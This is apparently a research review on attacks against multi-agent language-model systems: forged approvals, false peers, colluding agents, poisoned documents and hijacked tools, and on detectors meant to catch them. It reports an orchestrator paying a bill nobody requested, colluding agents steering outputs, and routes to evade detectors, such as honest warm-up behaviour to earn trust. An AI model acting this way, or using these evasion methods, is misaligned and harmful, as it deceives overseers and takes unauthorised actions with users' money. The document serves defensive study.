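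They describe an agent's belief in each possible answer with a number, αₖ. The chance that the agent gives answer *k* is αₖ divided by the sum of all these numbers. After a round of debate, the agent's own answer gains a weight *w*ₛ and the peer's answer gains *w*ₚ. If *S* is the new sum, the chance of switching minus the chance of staying is

[(α_peer − α_own) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)] / *S*.

The first difference reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects how it treats the labels. Without labels, the agent has no basis for weighting the two answers differently, so the second difference should disappear. The first should also average out to zero because all the agents share one model.

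With speaker labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19.2%. Without them, it switched in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. The labels shifted answers toward the peer's in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets.

Removing the labels reduced harmful changes more than useful ones. For the same model and questions, the rate at which a wrong peer overturned a correct answer fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which a correct peer fixed a wrong answer fell by 14.9%. This is a better tradeoff than most of the instructions Hussain and Nielbo tested produced.

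Anonymous answers suit a debate in which every agent is about equally reliable. They are less suitable when an attacker controls one of the agents, because a planted answer then gets the same weight as the model's own. If the attacker posts five false answers, the model's own becomes one of six unlabeled answers. The invoice system could not use anonymous answers either, because the company needs approvals from both the checker and the accountant, and its orchestrator must identify who gave each one.

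### Why the two sets of rates differ

Hu and Qu report that numbered people overturned 57.4% of correct answers, while Soffer and colleagues report 13.3% conformity to numbered participants. Differences between the models explain only part of this gap. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. None of the three conformed more than 16.9% of the time in Soffer and colleagues' study, but their harmful revision rates with Hu and Qu's numbered people ranged from 48.5% to 77.8%.

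The procedures differed in several ways. Hu and Qu left the model's first answer in the conversation and asked again, which may suggest to the model that its answer was wrong. Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation, so the model had no earlier answer to revise, and told it to be confident in its judgement. The peers in their study gave only a letter, whereas Hu and Qu's inserted lines read "The answer is" followed by the option. Hu and Qu also chose the wrong option that each model found most plausible.

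The harmful revision rate counts every change from a right answer to a wrong one, while conformity counts only changes to the majority's answer. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because only 4.4% of responses in the study by Soffer and colleagues were valid options that matched neither the correct answer nor the majority's.

The comparisons within each study are more informative than the rates themselves. Soffer and colleagues found that labels can make a model more or less responsive to the same wrong answer. In both studies, labels that suggested reliability made a wrong majority more persuasive. Soffer and colleagues did not test an answer without a speaker, so their results do not establish how much of the 13.3% came from the text alone.

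### What verified names can change

If the bus verifies every sender, the reader can no longer send a message as the checker, and an outsider cannot claim an auditor's credential. A program that counts approvals by verified sender would also ignore the two forged approvals in the invoice case.

Removing false speakers from a message gives a language model only limited protection if their answer remains. In Hu and Qu's main test, removing only the false expert panel would lower the harmful revision rate from 79.4% to 66.5%. Correcting a false headcount by replacing six named speakers with one had a similarly limited effect, lowering the rate from 62.7% to 51.3%. With the same two models, a simple request to double-check produced a rate of 7.5%. These figures come from small models answering exam questions and do not predict how often an orchestrator would release a payment.

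A message can also be false even when its sender is verified. The dishonest supplier's document can lead the reader to write, under its own verified name, that the invoice has passed every check. An honest agent can later repeat the claim under another verified name without having looked at the invoice. The orchestrator is also in a weaker position than the models in these experiments, because they had worked out the correct answer before they read the false one, while it has no answer of its own about what the checker decided.

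## What a false transcript costs and how well it can be detected

To forge the checker's approval, an attacker needs a text that looks like an approval and a way to put it on the bus. Writing the text takes almost no effort, but getting access to the bus may be hard, and this affects which kinds of detection are worthwhile.

### The text and the access

Suppose the attacker has a commercial model write six replies of 150 tokens each, or 900 tokens in all. At an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, the cost is

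900 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.018,

or 1.8 cents. A model ten times as expensive would raise it to 18 cents. The dishonest supplier in the invoice case does not pay even that, because the company's own reader writes the approvals at the company's expense.

Controlled studies have produced large effects with less text. Hussain and Nielbo's scripted peers gave one-line answers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) inserted a wrong answer into six short stock sentences attributed to six named people. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each question in their own words, read the sentences and answered again. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the second answer supported the wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this probability averaged 14.2% when the models answered again without reading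 the sentences and 32.6% when they read them first. It also more than doubled on two other question sets. A template-filling program can produce such sentences without a language model.

Additional copies may also be unnecessary. When Guerra and colleagues repeated the same text six times without names, the average rating of the revised answers changed by about 0.02 points or less on a five-point scale. Attributing the text to named people lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.15 points. In Hu and Qu's multiple-choice tests, plain labels such as "Person 1" weakened the effect on average, so whether a name strengthens the effect seems to depend on the task. A name adds only a few tokens.

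The researchers in these studies controlled the prompt, so write access cost them nothing. A real attacker has to find a leaked key, supply an agent that the company adopts, or write a document that takes over the reader. Let *A* be the cost of access, *c* the cost of the text for one attempt, *q* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *n* the number of attempts before the defender closes the access. The average cost per success is then

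(*A* + *nc*) / (*nq*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that access costs $500, the text for each attempt costs 1.8 cents, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. An attacker who loses access after one attempt pays about $5,000 per success, while one who gets a hundred attempts pays about $50. The text adds almost nothing to either total, so a detector raises the attacker's costs mainly by ending access early. To do that, it must identify the writer as well as the suspicious message.

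### Unusual wording

Some detectors look for text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is *perplexity*. For a message of *n* tokens *w*ᵢ in a context *C*, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | earlier tokens, *C*)),

which is low when each token is easy to predict from what came before. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, tested a perplexity filter against four attacks on groups of agents. It caught 43% to 65% of the malicious messages and wrongly flagged 2% to 6% of messages from attack-free runs.

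A forged approval would be hard for this filter to catch because real approvals are short and repetitive, so a copy of one is easy to predict. An honest message with a rare supplier name, a piece of code or a sentence in another language could look more suspicious.

Classifiers trained on known attacks can learn the wording of those attacks, which may not help them detect new ones. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a word-frequency classifier on recorded agent runs. When trained and tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, it had an AUROC of 0.996, where 0.5 is chance. When trained on another benchmark and tested on AgentDojo, it scored 0.520. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised runs and in none of its benign ones, so a classifier could do very well by recognising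 those phrases.

Ready-made detectors have a similar problem. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared how released prompt-injection detectors rank on different benchmarks, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA, another injection benchmark, and only 0.28 even between two benchmarks built around agents. A company that chose the top detector on one benchmark could easily get one that works poorly on its own messages.

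### Similarity between supposed peers

One writer posing as several peers may reuse the same phrases or make the same mistake in every answer. Software can compare the messages and flag any that are too alike. But it would often flag honest agents too, because they may run on the same model, read the same documents and use the same approval form, and because they should agree on easy questions.

An attacker can easily defeat a simple comparison by rewording each message, which hardly weakened the effect in Hu and Qu's tests.

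Other methods look for the agent that differs most from the rest. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes a baseline called PREM, which represents the agents and their connections as a graph, on the assumption that an abnormal agent will stand out from its neighbours. If most answers are forged, an honest agent that disagrees could stand out instead. In tests reported in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), PREM wrongly flagged between 26% and 52% of honest agents when all the agents worked in fixed rounds, and between 45% and 61% when they ran at irregular times.

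### Contradiction with known facts

A detector can also compare a message's claims with a database, a web search or a model's stored knowledge. This can catch honest mistakes as well as forgeries, but it fails when the source has no record of the event. For example, no public source contains the checker's decision on a particular invoice. An out-of-date database may also cause a false alarm when a message correctly describes a new supplier.

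A fact-checker that examines each statement separately can also miss a selection of true statements that leads models to a false conclusion. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on such selections, using material from six real news events. On average, the eight proprietary models accepted the false conclusion in 74.4% of trials and the six open-weight models in 70.6%. The rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. When the first models' reports were then judged by other models or by majority vote, the false conclusion was accepted more than 60% of the time.

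According to the paper's abstract, stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, but the results are mixed. Open-weight models trained for reasoning were more susceptible than ordinary models of similar size, but among OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the rate fell from 85.5% for the smallest to 65.9% for the largest. The researchers ran all the tests in a simulated social network and did not test the defences they proposed. The result still shows a limit of fact-checking, since confirming that every statement is true may not test the inference that connects them.

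### Attention patterns

He and colleagues developed a detector called A-Trust that looks at how a model processes a message. When a language model reads text, its *attention heads* assign weights to earlier tokens, which determine how much each one contributes to the next step. Llama-3.1-8B, the model A-Trust uses by default, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For head *h* in layer *l*, let α*ᵢ* be the weight from the last token to token *i* of a message *M* with |*M*| tokens. A-Trust takes the geometric mean,

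Attn(*M*) = (∏ α*ᵢ*)^(1/|*M*|),

and averages it over the layers, which leaves 32 numbers, one for each head position. Six logistic regressions then convert these numbers into the probabilities of six faults. The researchers trained the regressions on a set of more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message had exactly one kind of fault. The table gives the results at the thresholds they chose.

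| Fault | Faulty messages caught | Messages without that fault wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the task | 99% | 2% |
| Unclear | 98% | 9% |
| Poorly written | 95% | 6% |
| Illogical | 95% | 9% |
| Biased | 93% | 10% |
| Factually wrong | 91% | 33% |

The weakest result is for factual errors, the fault most relevant to a well-written forgery. He et al. explain that the model may not know the fact being checked. In later tests, they sent uncertain cases to a second model with access to Google Search. Search could help with public facts but not with the checker's decision.

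A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages across the four attacks and flagged 7% to 10% of messages from attack-free runs. A model asked directly to rate each message caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. A-Trust took 0.41 seconds per message, and the direct rating took 11.7 seconds. A-Trust also worked when Llama-3.1-8B inspected messages from agents running on GPT-4o, so a company can use it with agents whose internals it cannot see.

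Filtering the messages reduced the damage but also removed some useful information. In a fully connected group answering physics questions, an attack that spread misinformation raised the error rate from 39.6% to 63.9%. With the A-Trust filter, the error rate was 46.8% under attack and 42.6% without an attack. He et al. write that the filter lowered accuracy without an attack by less than two percentage points in every setting, but their results show losses of up to 4.1 points.

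A-Trust also keeps a record of each agent and removes any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this rule identified every malicious agent and removed no honest ones. It works against an attacker that interferes constantly, but a reader agent that posts one forged approval after hundreds of honest summaries would stay far below the limit.

He et al. did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. They argue that an attacker would need access to the trust system to refine a message against its scores. But they released their code and data, and the default scoring model is openly available, so an attacker could build a similar detector and test drafts on it. They acknowledge that subtle, well-formed messages are harder to catch.

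An attacker can also exploit a good reputation. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested a different defence, which gave agents trust scores during a warm-up period and then froze the scores. An attacker that answered honestly during the warm-up later succeeded 61% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, which was well above its success rate with no trust defence. Updating the scores occasionally after the warm-up restored much of the protection.

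Detectors can also use a model's attention to look for injected commands. *PVDetector* (2026) describes a method that monitors attention heads that normally focus on the system instruction and raises an alarm when their attention moves away from it. A false approval contains no command, so it may not cause the same shift.

A newer detector, AcMAS, examines the agent that writes a message instead of a model that reads it. Xu and colleagues record the final layer's activations at the last token an agent generates. They average such activations over normal runs to get a reference direction *μ*, then give a new activation *h* the score

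*δ* = 1 − ⟨*h*/‖*h*‖, *μ*⟩.

AcMAS counts an agent as compromised if its score exceeds a threshold. In tests, it caught 92% to 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest ones, including in attacks that imitated the format and style of ordinary messages. The AcMAS paper mentions A-Trust but does not include it in the comparison, so these figures do not show which is better.

AcMAS might detect when a hidden instruction makes the reader agent write two approvals. It requires access to the model's activations, which companies usually lack for commercial models. If an outsider posted directly to the bus, AcMAS would have no activations to measure, because no monitored agent would have generated the message. A new kind of task can also weaken detection until the company collects some normal runs to update the reference. Xu and colleagues leave attackers who gradually shift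 the activations to future work.

### A model as the judge

A company could also ask another model to read the whole discussion and decide whether to trust the result. Guerra and colleagues tested whether the discussion affects such a judge. Six models rated the same answer twice on a five-point scale, once without the peers' messages and once with them. Because the answer did not change, any systematic difference in the ratings came from the messages.

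Their statistical model describes judge *j*'s rating of answer *i* through the quantity

*α*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ) + *γ*ⱼ*d*ᵢ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the answer's quality, *β*ⱼ the judge's strictness and *α*ⱼ how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge sees the peers. The value of *d*ᵢ is +1 if all the peers are right, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong. A positive *γ*ⱼ therefore means that wrong peers lower the rating of an unchanged answer, and a negative one means that they raise it.

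On TruthfulQA, *γ* was +0.637 for Mistral-7B, close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, and negative for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. With the last four judges, a wrong consensus tended to raise the rating of the answer under review. The statistical model does not include whether that answer agreed with the peers, so this result does not prove that the judges followed them.

The judges were unreliable even without the peers. The four open-weight judges agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's α was 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They gave correct reference answers an average of 3.91 points and wrong ones 2.32. When they had the answer key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, which roughly doubled the gap. A judge that has only the bus transcript lacks such an independent source of truth, and its verdict may depend on which model the company chose. Guerra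 and colleagues suggest having the judge rate the answer before reading the discussion, which would at least expose any later change in its rating.

### Mismatch with execution logs

An *execution log* records which agents the software ran, when, and what they produced. To verify an approval, a program looks up whether the checker ran on that invoice and approved it. In the invoice case, it would find that the reader ran but the checker did not.

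*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) addresses a similar problem, detecting unauthorised AI agents on company computers. In one test, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and made the same pattern of network connections, differing only in the remote service they contacted. A rule based on behaviour alone had to flag both or neither, while a rule that also identified the remote service flagged only the agent. Similarly, a real and a forged approval can contain the same words and differ only in their recorded origin.

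The lookup misses falsehoods from agents that really ran. If the reader persuades the checker to approve a bad invoice, the log contains a genuine approval. The lookup also misses a forgery if the attacker can write to the log, or if the log records only that the checker ran and not which invoice it examined.

False alarms come from ordinary faults, such as a late log entry, a repeated job with a new identifier, or an employee who approved an invoice outside the system. Security tests may not show how often these faults occur. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that the published tests of several graph-based detectors concentrate on attacks rather than harmless faults such as outdated state. A company would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own records.

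### When forgeries are rare

Suppose one message in 1,000 is forged, and a detector catches 95% of forged messages but wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. For every 1,000 messages, it raises on average 0.95 correct alerts and 999 × 0.02 = 19.98 false ones, so about 4.5% of its alerts are correct.

If *π* is the share of forged messages, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alerts, called *precision*, is

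*πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

On a test set in which half the messages are forged, the same detector would have 98% precision. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 published evaluations of detectors for agent runs and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the 11 varied this share. The next table applies the formula to measured rates, assuming one attack in 1,000. The rows count different things, so the table illustrates the effect of rarity and does not rank the detectors.

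| Detector and test | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct alerts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Trust, misinformation in a chain solving mathematics problems (He and colleagues) | 80.4% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| AcMAS, compromised agents answering common-sense questions (Xu and colleagues) | 95% | 4% | 2.3% |
| Logistic regression on tool use, whole agent runs (Abbasi and colleagues) | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
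| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a monitor of actions, whole agent runs (Abbasi and colleagues) | 88.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% |

Precision also depends on the kind of honest activity. With attacks at 2%, the logistic regression's precision was 11.7% when all the honest runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all harmless runs designed to resemble attacks. In a payment system, legitimate urgent invoices and changes to bank details might resemble attacks in the same way.

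False alarms also take up staff time. If an employee needs five minutes to check each one, the 20 false alarms in the invented example take 100 minutes, while the attacker's text cost less than two cents. If the system instead blocks flagged messages automatically, it blocks genuine approvals too. For half its alerts to be correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095%, or roughly one genuine message in 1,050.

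A second check can help greatly if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same 95% and 2% rates and its errors are independent of the first detector's. Requiring both to raise an alarm would still catch 90% of forgeries and increase precision to 69%. Two detectors that both read the wording will probably share many errors. A log lookup uses different evidence, and a program can run it on every approval, whether or not the wording looks suspicious.

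### When "undetectable" is true

Some forgeries cannot be detected from their text alone. Let *P* be the distribution of real approvals and *Q* the distribution of forged ones. For every text-based detector, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is at most the *total variation distance* between *P* and *Q*, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of texts. If forged approvals use the same wordings as real ones, at the same frequencies, this distance is zero. A detector that catches 95% of the forgeries will then also flag 95% of the real approvals, however capable the model it uses.

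The argument fails once the detector can also read a complete log that the attacker cannot alter. The log contains a matching run of the checker for a real approval but not for a forged one, so the detector can distinguish them even when their wording is identical. The log would also expose Cui and Du's Sybil agents, because it would contain no runs for the extra peers. A provenance system could use the log to reject a forgery before delivery.

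Even a perfect log of who wrote each message would not reveal some deceptions, such as the true but misleading statements in *Lying with Truths*. If the reader's summary omits a warning and the checker approves the invoice as a result, the log will correctly show that the checker approved it, but someone has to read the original invoice to find the error.

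## False peers in debate and voting

A log can expose a forged approval, but many systems rely on agents to catch one another's errors by debating. The agents first *propose* answers alone, then *revise* them after reading one another's. Finally, the system *decides* on one output by counting votes or having an orchestrator choose.

An attacker can plant a falsehood before the first stage, in the task or in a document that an agent will read. A compromised agent can send its false answer to its peers during revision and to the orchestrator at the end. Anyone who can write to the message bus can add messages from invented peers at either point. The false answer may persuade honest agents to abandon a correct one, or it may be chosen as the final answer even if they keep the correct one.

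Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, calculate how much an attacker can lower the accuracy of a majority vote without persuading any other agent. Suppose three agents answer independently and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 89.6% if *p* is 0.8. If an attacker controls one agent and always answers wrongly, the majority is right only when both other agents are, and the probability falls by 25.6 percentage points to *p*², or 64%.

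### One adversary among three agents

Amayuelas and colleagues also ran such debates with real models. They instructed one of three agents to argue for a wrong answer. The agents answered independently in the first round, and a majority vote decided the answer after the third. The adversary ran on the same model as the honest agents. The table shows the share of correct answers in the first and last rounds for two of the five models and two of the four question sets.

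| Model and questions | Honest agents | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% → 28.3% | 47.2% → 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 61.6% → 33.5% | 55.6% → 26.0% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 66.6% → 65.3% | 57.4% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 85.0% → 83.5% | 81.0% → 75.0% |

The adversary persuaded many GPT-3.5 agents but hardly any GPT-4o agents. Even so, the accuracy of the GPT-4o majority vote on MMLU fell by six points, while the honest agents' accuracy fell by only 1.5. The adversary's own behaviour probably explains most of the difference. It gave the correct answer, against its instructions, in 33% of first rounds but only 16% of last rounds, so its vote was wrong more often by the end.

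GPT-4o's resistance therefore partly reflects a weak attacker, because of that disobedience. When the researchers had the adversary write several arguments and send the most persuasive one, the accuracy of GPT-4o's majority vote on TruthfulQA fell 5 points over the debate instead of rising 2.6. Extending debates to as many as nine rounds did not help misled agents recover. A warning about possible deception helped most models but not all.

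### Six attacks on a debate

In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of attacks. They built their debates in AutoGen 0.7.5, with five agents, an orchestrator and one round of revision. The orchestrator is a language model that reads the agents' final answers, reasons and reported evidence, then writes the output. Only the orchestrator can use *write tools*, which change files, send messages or move money. All the agents ran on GPT-4o unless stated otherwise.

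The benchmark has 356 tasks: 200 questions, 56 *workspace* tasks that involve files, email or a bank account, and 100 harmful requests. Combining them with different attacks gives 3,958 test cases. The *attack success rate* for accuracy is the share of tasks that the system answers wrongly under attack, out of those it answers correctly without one. The *amplification factor* is a rate in the debate divided by the same rate for a single agent under the same attack. Debate weakens the attack if the factor is below 1 and amplifies it if the factor is above 1.

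| Attack | What the attacker changes | Success rate in debate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The task text sent to every agent | 2.38% (harmful requests) | 0.88 |
| Indirect injection | A file, email or other resource | 100% (workspace tasks) | 1.05 |
| Retrieval poisoning | Documents in three agents' databases | 60.38% | 0.74 |
| Tool hijacking | The description of a tool | 49.06% | 0.87 |
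| Coordinated agents | The instructions of three colluding agents | 28.30% | – |
| Compromised orchestrator | The orchestrator's instructions | 100% | – |

The last four rows use factual questions, so their success rates can be compared with one another but not with those in the first two rows. The compromised orchestrator succeeded every time because it writes the output itself and can ignore the debate.

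In retrieval poisoning, each agent searches its own copy of a document database, and the attacker adds false documents to three of the five copies. When asked which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics, the three agents with poisoned copies answered John Clarke, and the two with clean copies correctly answered John Clauser. No agent changed its answer during the debate. The orchestrator chose Clauser, explaining that reliable sources did not support Clarke. A single agent with the poisoned documents answered Clarke and described the documents as several independent sources.

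An amplification factor of 0.74 implies that poisoning succeeded against the single agent about 82% of the time. However, two of the debating agents could search clean databases and the single agent could not, so the benefit may come as much from the additional evidence as from the discussion. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated trading system, where agents with different information sources dampened false signals that strongly affected a single agent.

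### When three of five agents collude

Liu and colleagues ran the coordinated attack by replacing the instructions of one to three agents. *Colluding* agents all supported the same wrong answer, *independent* agents each chose their own, and *inconsistent* agents told different peers different things. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Compromised agents | Colluding | Independent | Inconsistent |
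|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14.81% | 7.55% | – |
| Two | 16.98% | 11.32% | – |
| Three | 28.30% | 11.32% | 5.66% |

Three colluding agents out of five would win every majority vote, so their success rate under simple vote counting would be 100%. The orchestrator kept it to 28.30% because it could compare the agents' reasons and evidence. Collusion still worked better than independent lying, since independent liars often supported competing answers.

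Honest agents that were right at first rarely switched to a wrong answer, with at most 3.26% doing so in any configuration in the table. That figure is a percentage of individual agents, while the 28.30% is a percentage of outputs. Most of the damage still happened when the orchestrator made its decision, not because the colluders persuaded their peers.

Honest agents can contribute to a wrong output without adopting it, as happened in one debate about the highest-grossing film. Two honest agents correctly proposed *Avatar*, and three colluding agents proposed *Avengers: Endgame*. After reading the others' answers and searching again, one honest agent called the matter inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. The orchestrator then chose *Avengers: Endgame*, citing the agreement of the three colluding agents. The definition of the 3.26% figure does not specify whether an answer such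 as "inconclusive" counts as wrong, so the figure may miss some of the colluding agents' influence.

The output rate fell to 6.90% when all the agents and the orchestrator ran on GPT-5, and to 3.28% on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. These percentages fit 4 of 58 tasks and 2 of 61, compared with 15 of 53 for GPT-4o. The improvement over GPT-4o is large, but the gap between the two newer models could easily be due to chance. The test doesn't show whether the orchestrator judged evidence better, the honest agents defended their answers better, or the compromised agents followed their malicious instructions less faithfully. Additional rounds of revision made little difference with GPT-4o, where success rates were 26.92% after two rounds and 33.33% after three.

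Poisoned documents changed the output about twice as often as three colluding agents (60.38% against 28.30%). An agent with a poisoned database can cite documents it retrieved, while a colluding agent has to invent its evidence. In another version of the film debate, the orchestrator rejected three agents' answer partly because it judged their sources fabricated.

### Why unauthorised actions were more common

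Liu and colleagues also measured how often a run read or changed something the task did not authorise. When three colluding agents aimed for a wrong answer, this happened in 49% of tasks. When the researchers instead told the compromised agents to cause an unauthorised read or write, the rates were 100% and 96%.

Unlike a wrong answer, an unauthorised action can occur alongside the correct answer. For example, the orchestrator can name the right film and also create a file that nobody requested. A group also has more opportunities to break a rule, because one violation by any agent is enough. If each of five agents independently had a 10% chance of making an unauthorised call, the chance of at least one such call would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

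Some of these actions may be side effects of the system's design. In two versions of the film debate, the orchestrator saved its analysis or answer to a file, which was harmless but counts as unauthorised because question-answering tasks permit no writing. When the attacker poisoned documents only to change the answer, the debates produced unauthorised actions in 36% of tasks and the single agent in none. The measure counts a stray text file the same as a bank transfer, so the rates are a poor guide to the size of the harm. The rates were also much lower for GPT-5 (12%) and GPT-6 Astra (7%) when three colluding agents aimed for a wrong answer.

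In one workspace task, however, the debate did lead to a transfer of money. The user asked the system to read a file about a change of address and update the account. An attacker had inserted an instruction into the file to open a second file, an ordinary December bill. The instruction did not mention payment, but the bill contained a rental charge of 98.70, an account number and a request to pay.

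All five agents were honest, and they disagreed at first. Two recommended paying the bill. One called the bill unrelated to the address, another thought it might be relevant, and the fifth proposed only updating the address. After one round of revision, all five recommended the payment. The fifth agent now described both tasks as "essential updates to the user's account information". The orchestrator updated the address, sent the money and described the payment as part of the user's request.

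A single agent read the same two files, updated the address and stopped. The case is one run, and the single agent had different instructions and its own write tools, so the case cannot establish how often debate causes such payments. It does show that agents can agree, without any forged messages, on an action the user never requested.

### Private answers in a longer discussion

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found much more persuasion than Liu and colleagues did. Ten agents discussed a factual question in a chat for 16 rounds. None, one or three of them were adversaries that kept asserting the same false answer. The other agents had ordinary personas, such as teacher or engineer, and instructions to talk naturally. They had no documents to consult and no assignment to check claims.

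After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent the factual question in a separate call that its peers could not see. A language model labelled these private answers and judged whether each message in the chat supported the false claim. Across six models and 143 questions, the share of ordinary agents that ended with the false answer was 0.6% with no adversary, 44.8% with one and 60.5% with three.

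Much of this change was not visible in the public discussion. After seeing the claim, agents facing three adversaries gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in only 19.7% of their public messages. Agents that gave the false answer privately often ignored the claim in public or responded vaguely. Agents that privately still gave the true answer rejected the claim publicly in only 61.9% of their turns.

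Huang and colleagues asked agents to use both their knowledge and the discussion when answering privately, so a private answer may only report what the group discussed. To check this, they asked a sample of the agents again for the answer they themselves believed. The share giving the false answer fell from 58.8% to 53.1%, so the original wording explains only a small part of the effect. The agents had still just read the discussion, so these answers do not show that they had permanently lost the correct fact.

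On average, having honest peers gave agents little protection from an adversary. In the group of ten with one adversary, 39.3% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer, compared with 45.6% of agents that talked to the adversary one-on-one, a difference that could be due to chance. The direction of the difference varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer 83.3% of the time one-on-one and 45.9% in the group, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave it 46.7% of the time one-on-one and 70.7% in the group.

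### The premise behind a stated answer

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internals of models that had publicly given in to their peers. They asked two-step questions, such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model needs the intermediate fact that the building is in Spain, which Ni and Zou call the *bridge*. The model first answered correctly alone. Three scripted peers then agreed on a wrong answer without mentioning the correct bridge or a false one.

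Qwen3.5-4B changed 8% of its correct answers to the peers' answer, compared with 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. As each model began its second answer, the researchers applied a *Jacobian lens*, which uses a model's activations to estimate which words it is prepared to produce. They measured how often the correct bridge entity was among the top 100 candidates and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity.

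Among agents that gave in, the correct bridge appeared more often than the unrelated entity, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma. In Llama the difference was 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the model's first answer. The models could therefore recompute the original premise from the question while stating an answer that did not follow from it.

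A model can represent a premise without believing it. The question leads the model to represent Spain, and the agents that gave in also represented, to some extent, the bridge behind the peers' wrong answer. To test whether the correct bridge still affected the answer, Ni and Zou pushed the activations towards it. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of tests with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in Gemma and Llama.

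Hiding a model's own first answer from it also changed how often it gave in. The rate rose from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B and fell from 90% to 71% for Llama. A debate's result can therefore depend on whether the software shows each agent its own earlier answer.

### What each study measured

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The answer each honest agent reported after revising | At most 3.26% of correct answers became wrong |
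| Huang and colleagues | Messages in the shared chat, with three adversaries | 19.7% endorsed the false claim |
| Huang and colleagues | Answers hidden from peers, with three adversaries | 60.5% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer |
| Ni and Zou | Activations while an agent stated its peers' wrong answer | Traces of the original premise, clearest in three of four models |

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of written answer and found hidden agreement with the false claim. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou compared a written answer with the activations behind it and found hidden traces of the correct view. These findings seem opposed, but both could hold for the same agent, which could avoid the claim in the chat, give the false answer when asked privately and still represent the correct premise. Neither study recorded the chat, the private answer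 and the activations in the same agents.

The difference between the results of Liu and colleagues and those of Huang and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because both studies asked agents to answer directly after reading their peers' responses. The length of the discussion does not explain the difference, since five of the six models in the longer discussion reached half of their final rate of false answers within the first round.

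### Debate against independent voting

A designer can prevent persuasion by collecting the agents' answers before they read one another's. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared this kind of vote with three forms of debate, using five honest agents and seven sets of tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

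Most of the gain over a single agent therefore came from having several answers rather than from discussing them. The vote's lead over debate depends on the task. With Qwen2.5-7B, the lead came entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the form of debate with the highest average score reached 76%. On the other six sets, that form of debate averaged 73.4% and the vote averaged 73.2%.

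Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Suppose an agent gives the correct answer with probability *p*, and let *S* measure how firmly it holds its current beliefs. It reads *n* answers, of which *c* are correct, and its new probability is

*p*′ = (*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*).

If the peers an agent reads are also right with probability *p* on average, the expected value of *c* is *np*, and the expected value of *p*′ is (*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*. This makes *p* a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Under these assumptions, reading peers makes an agent more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others, with no gain on average.

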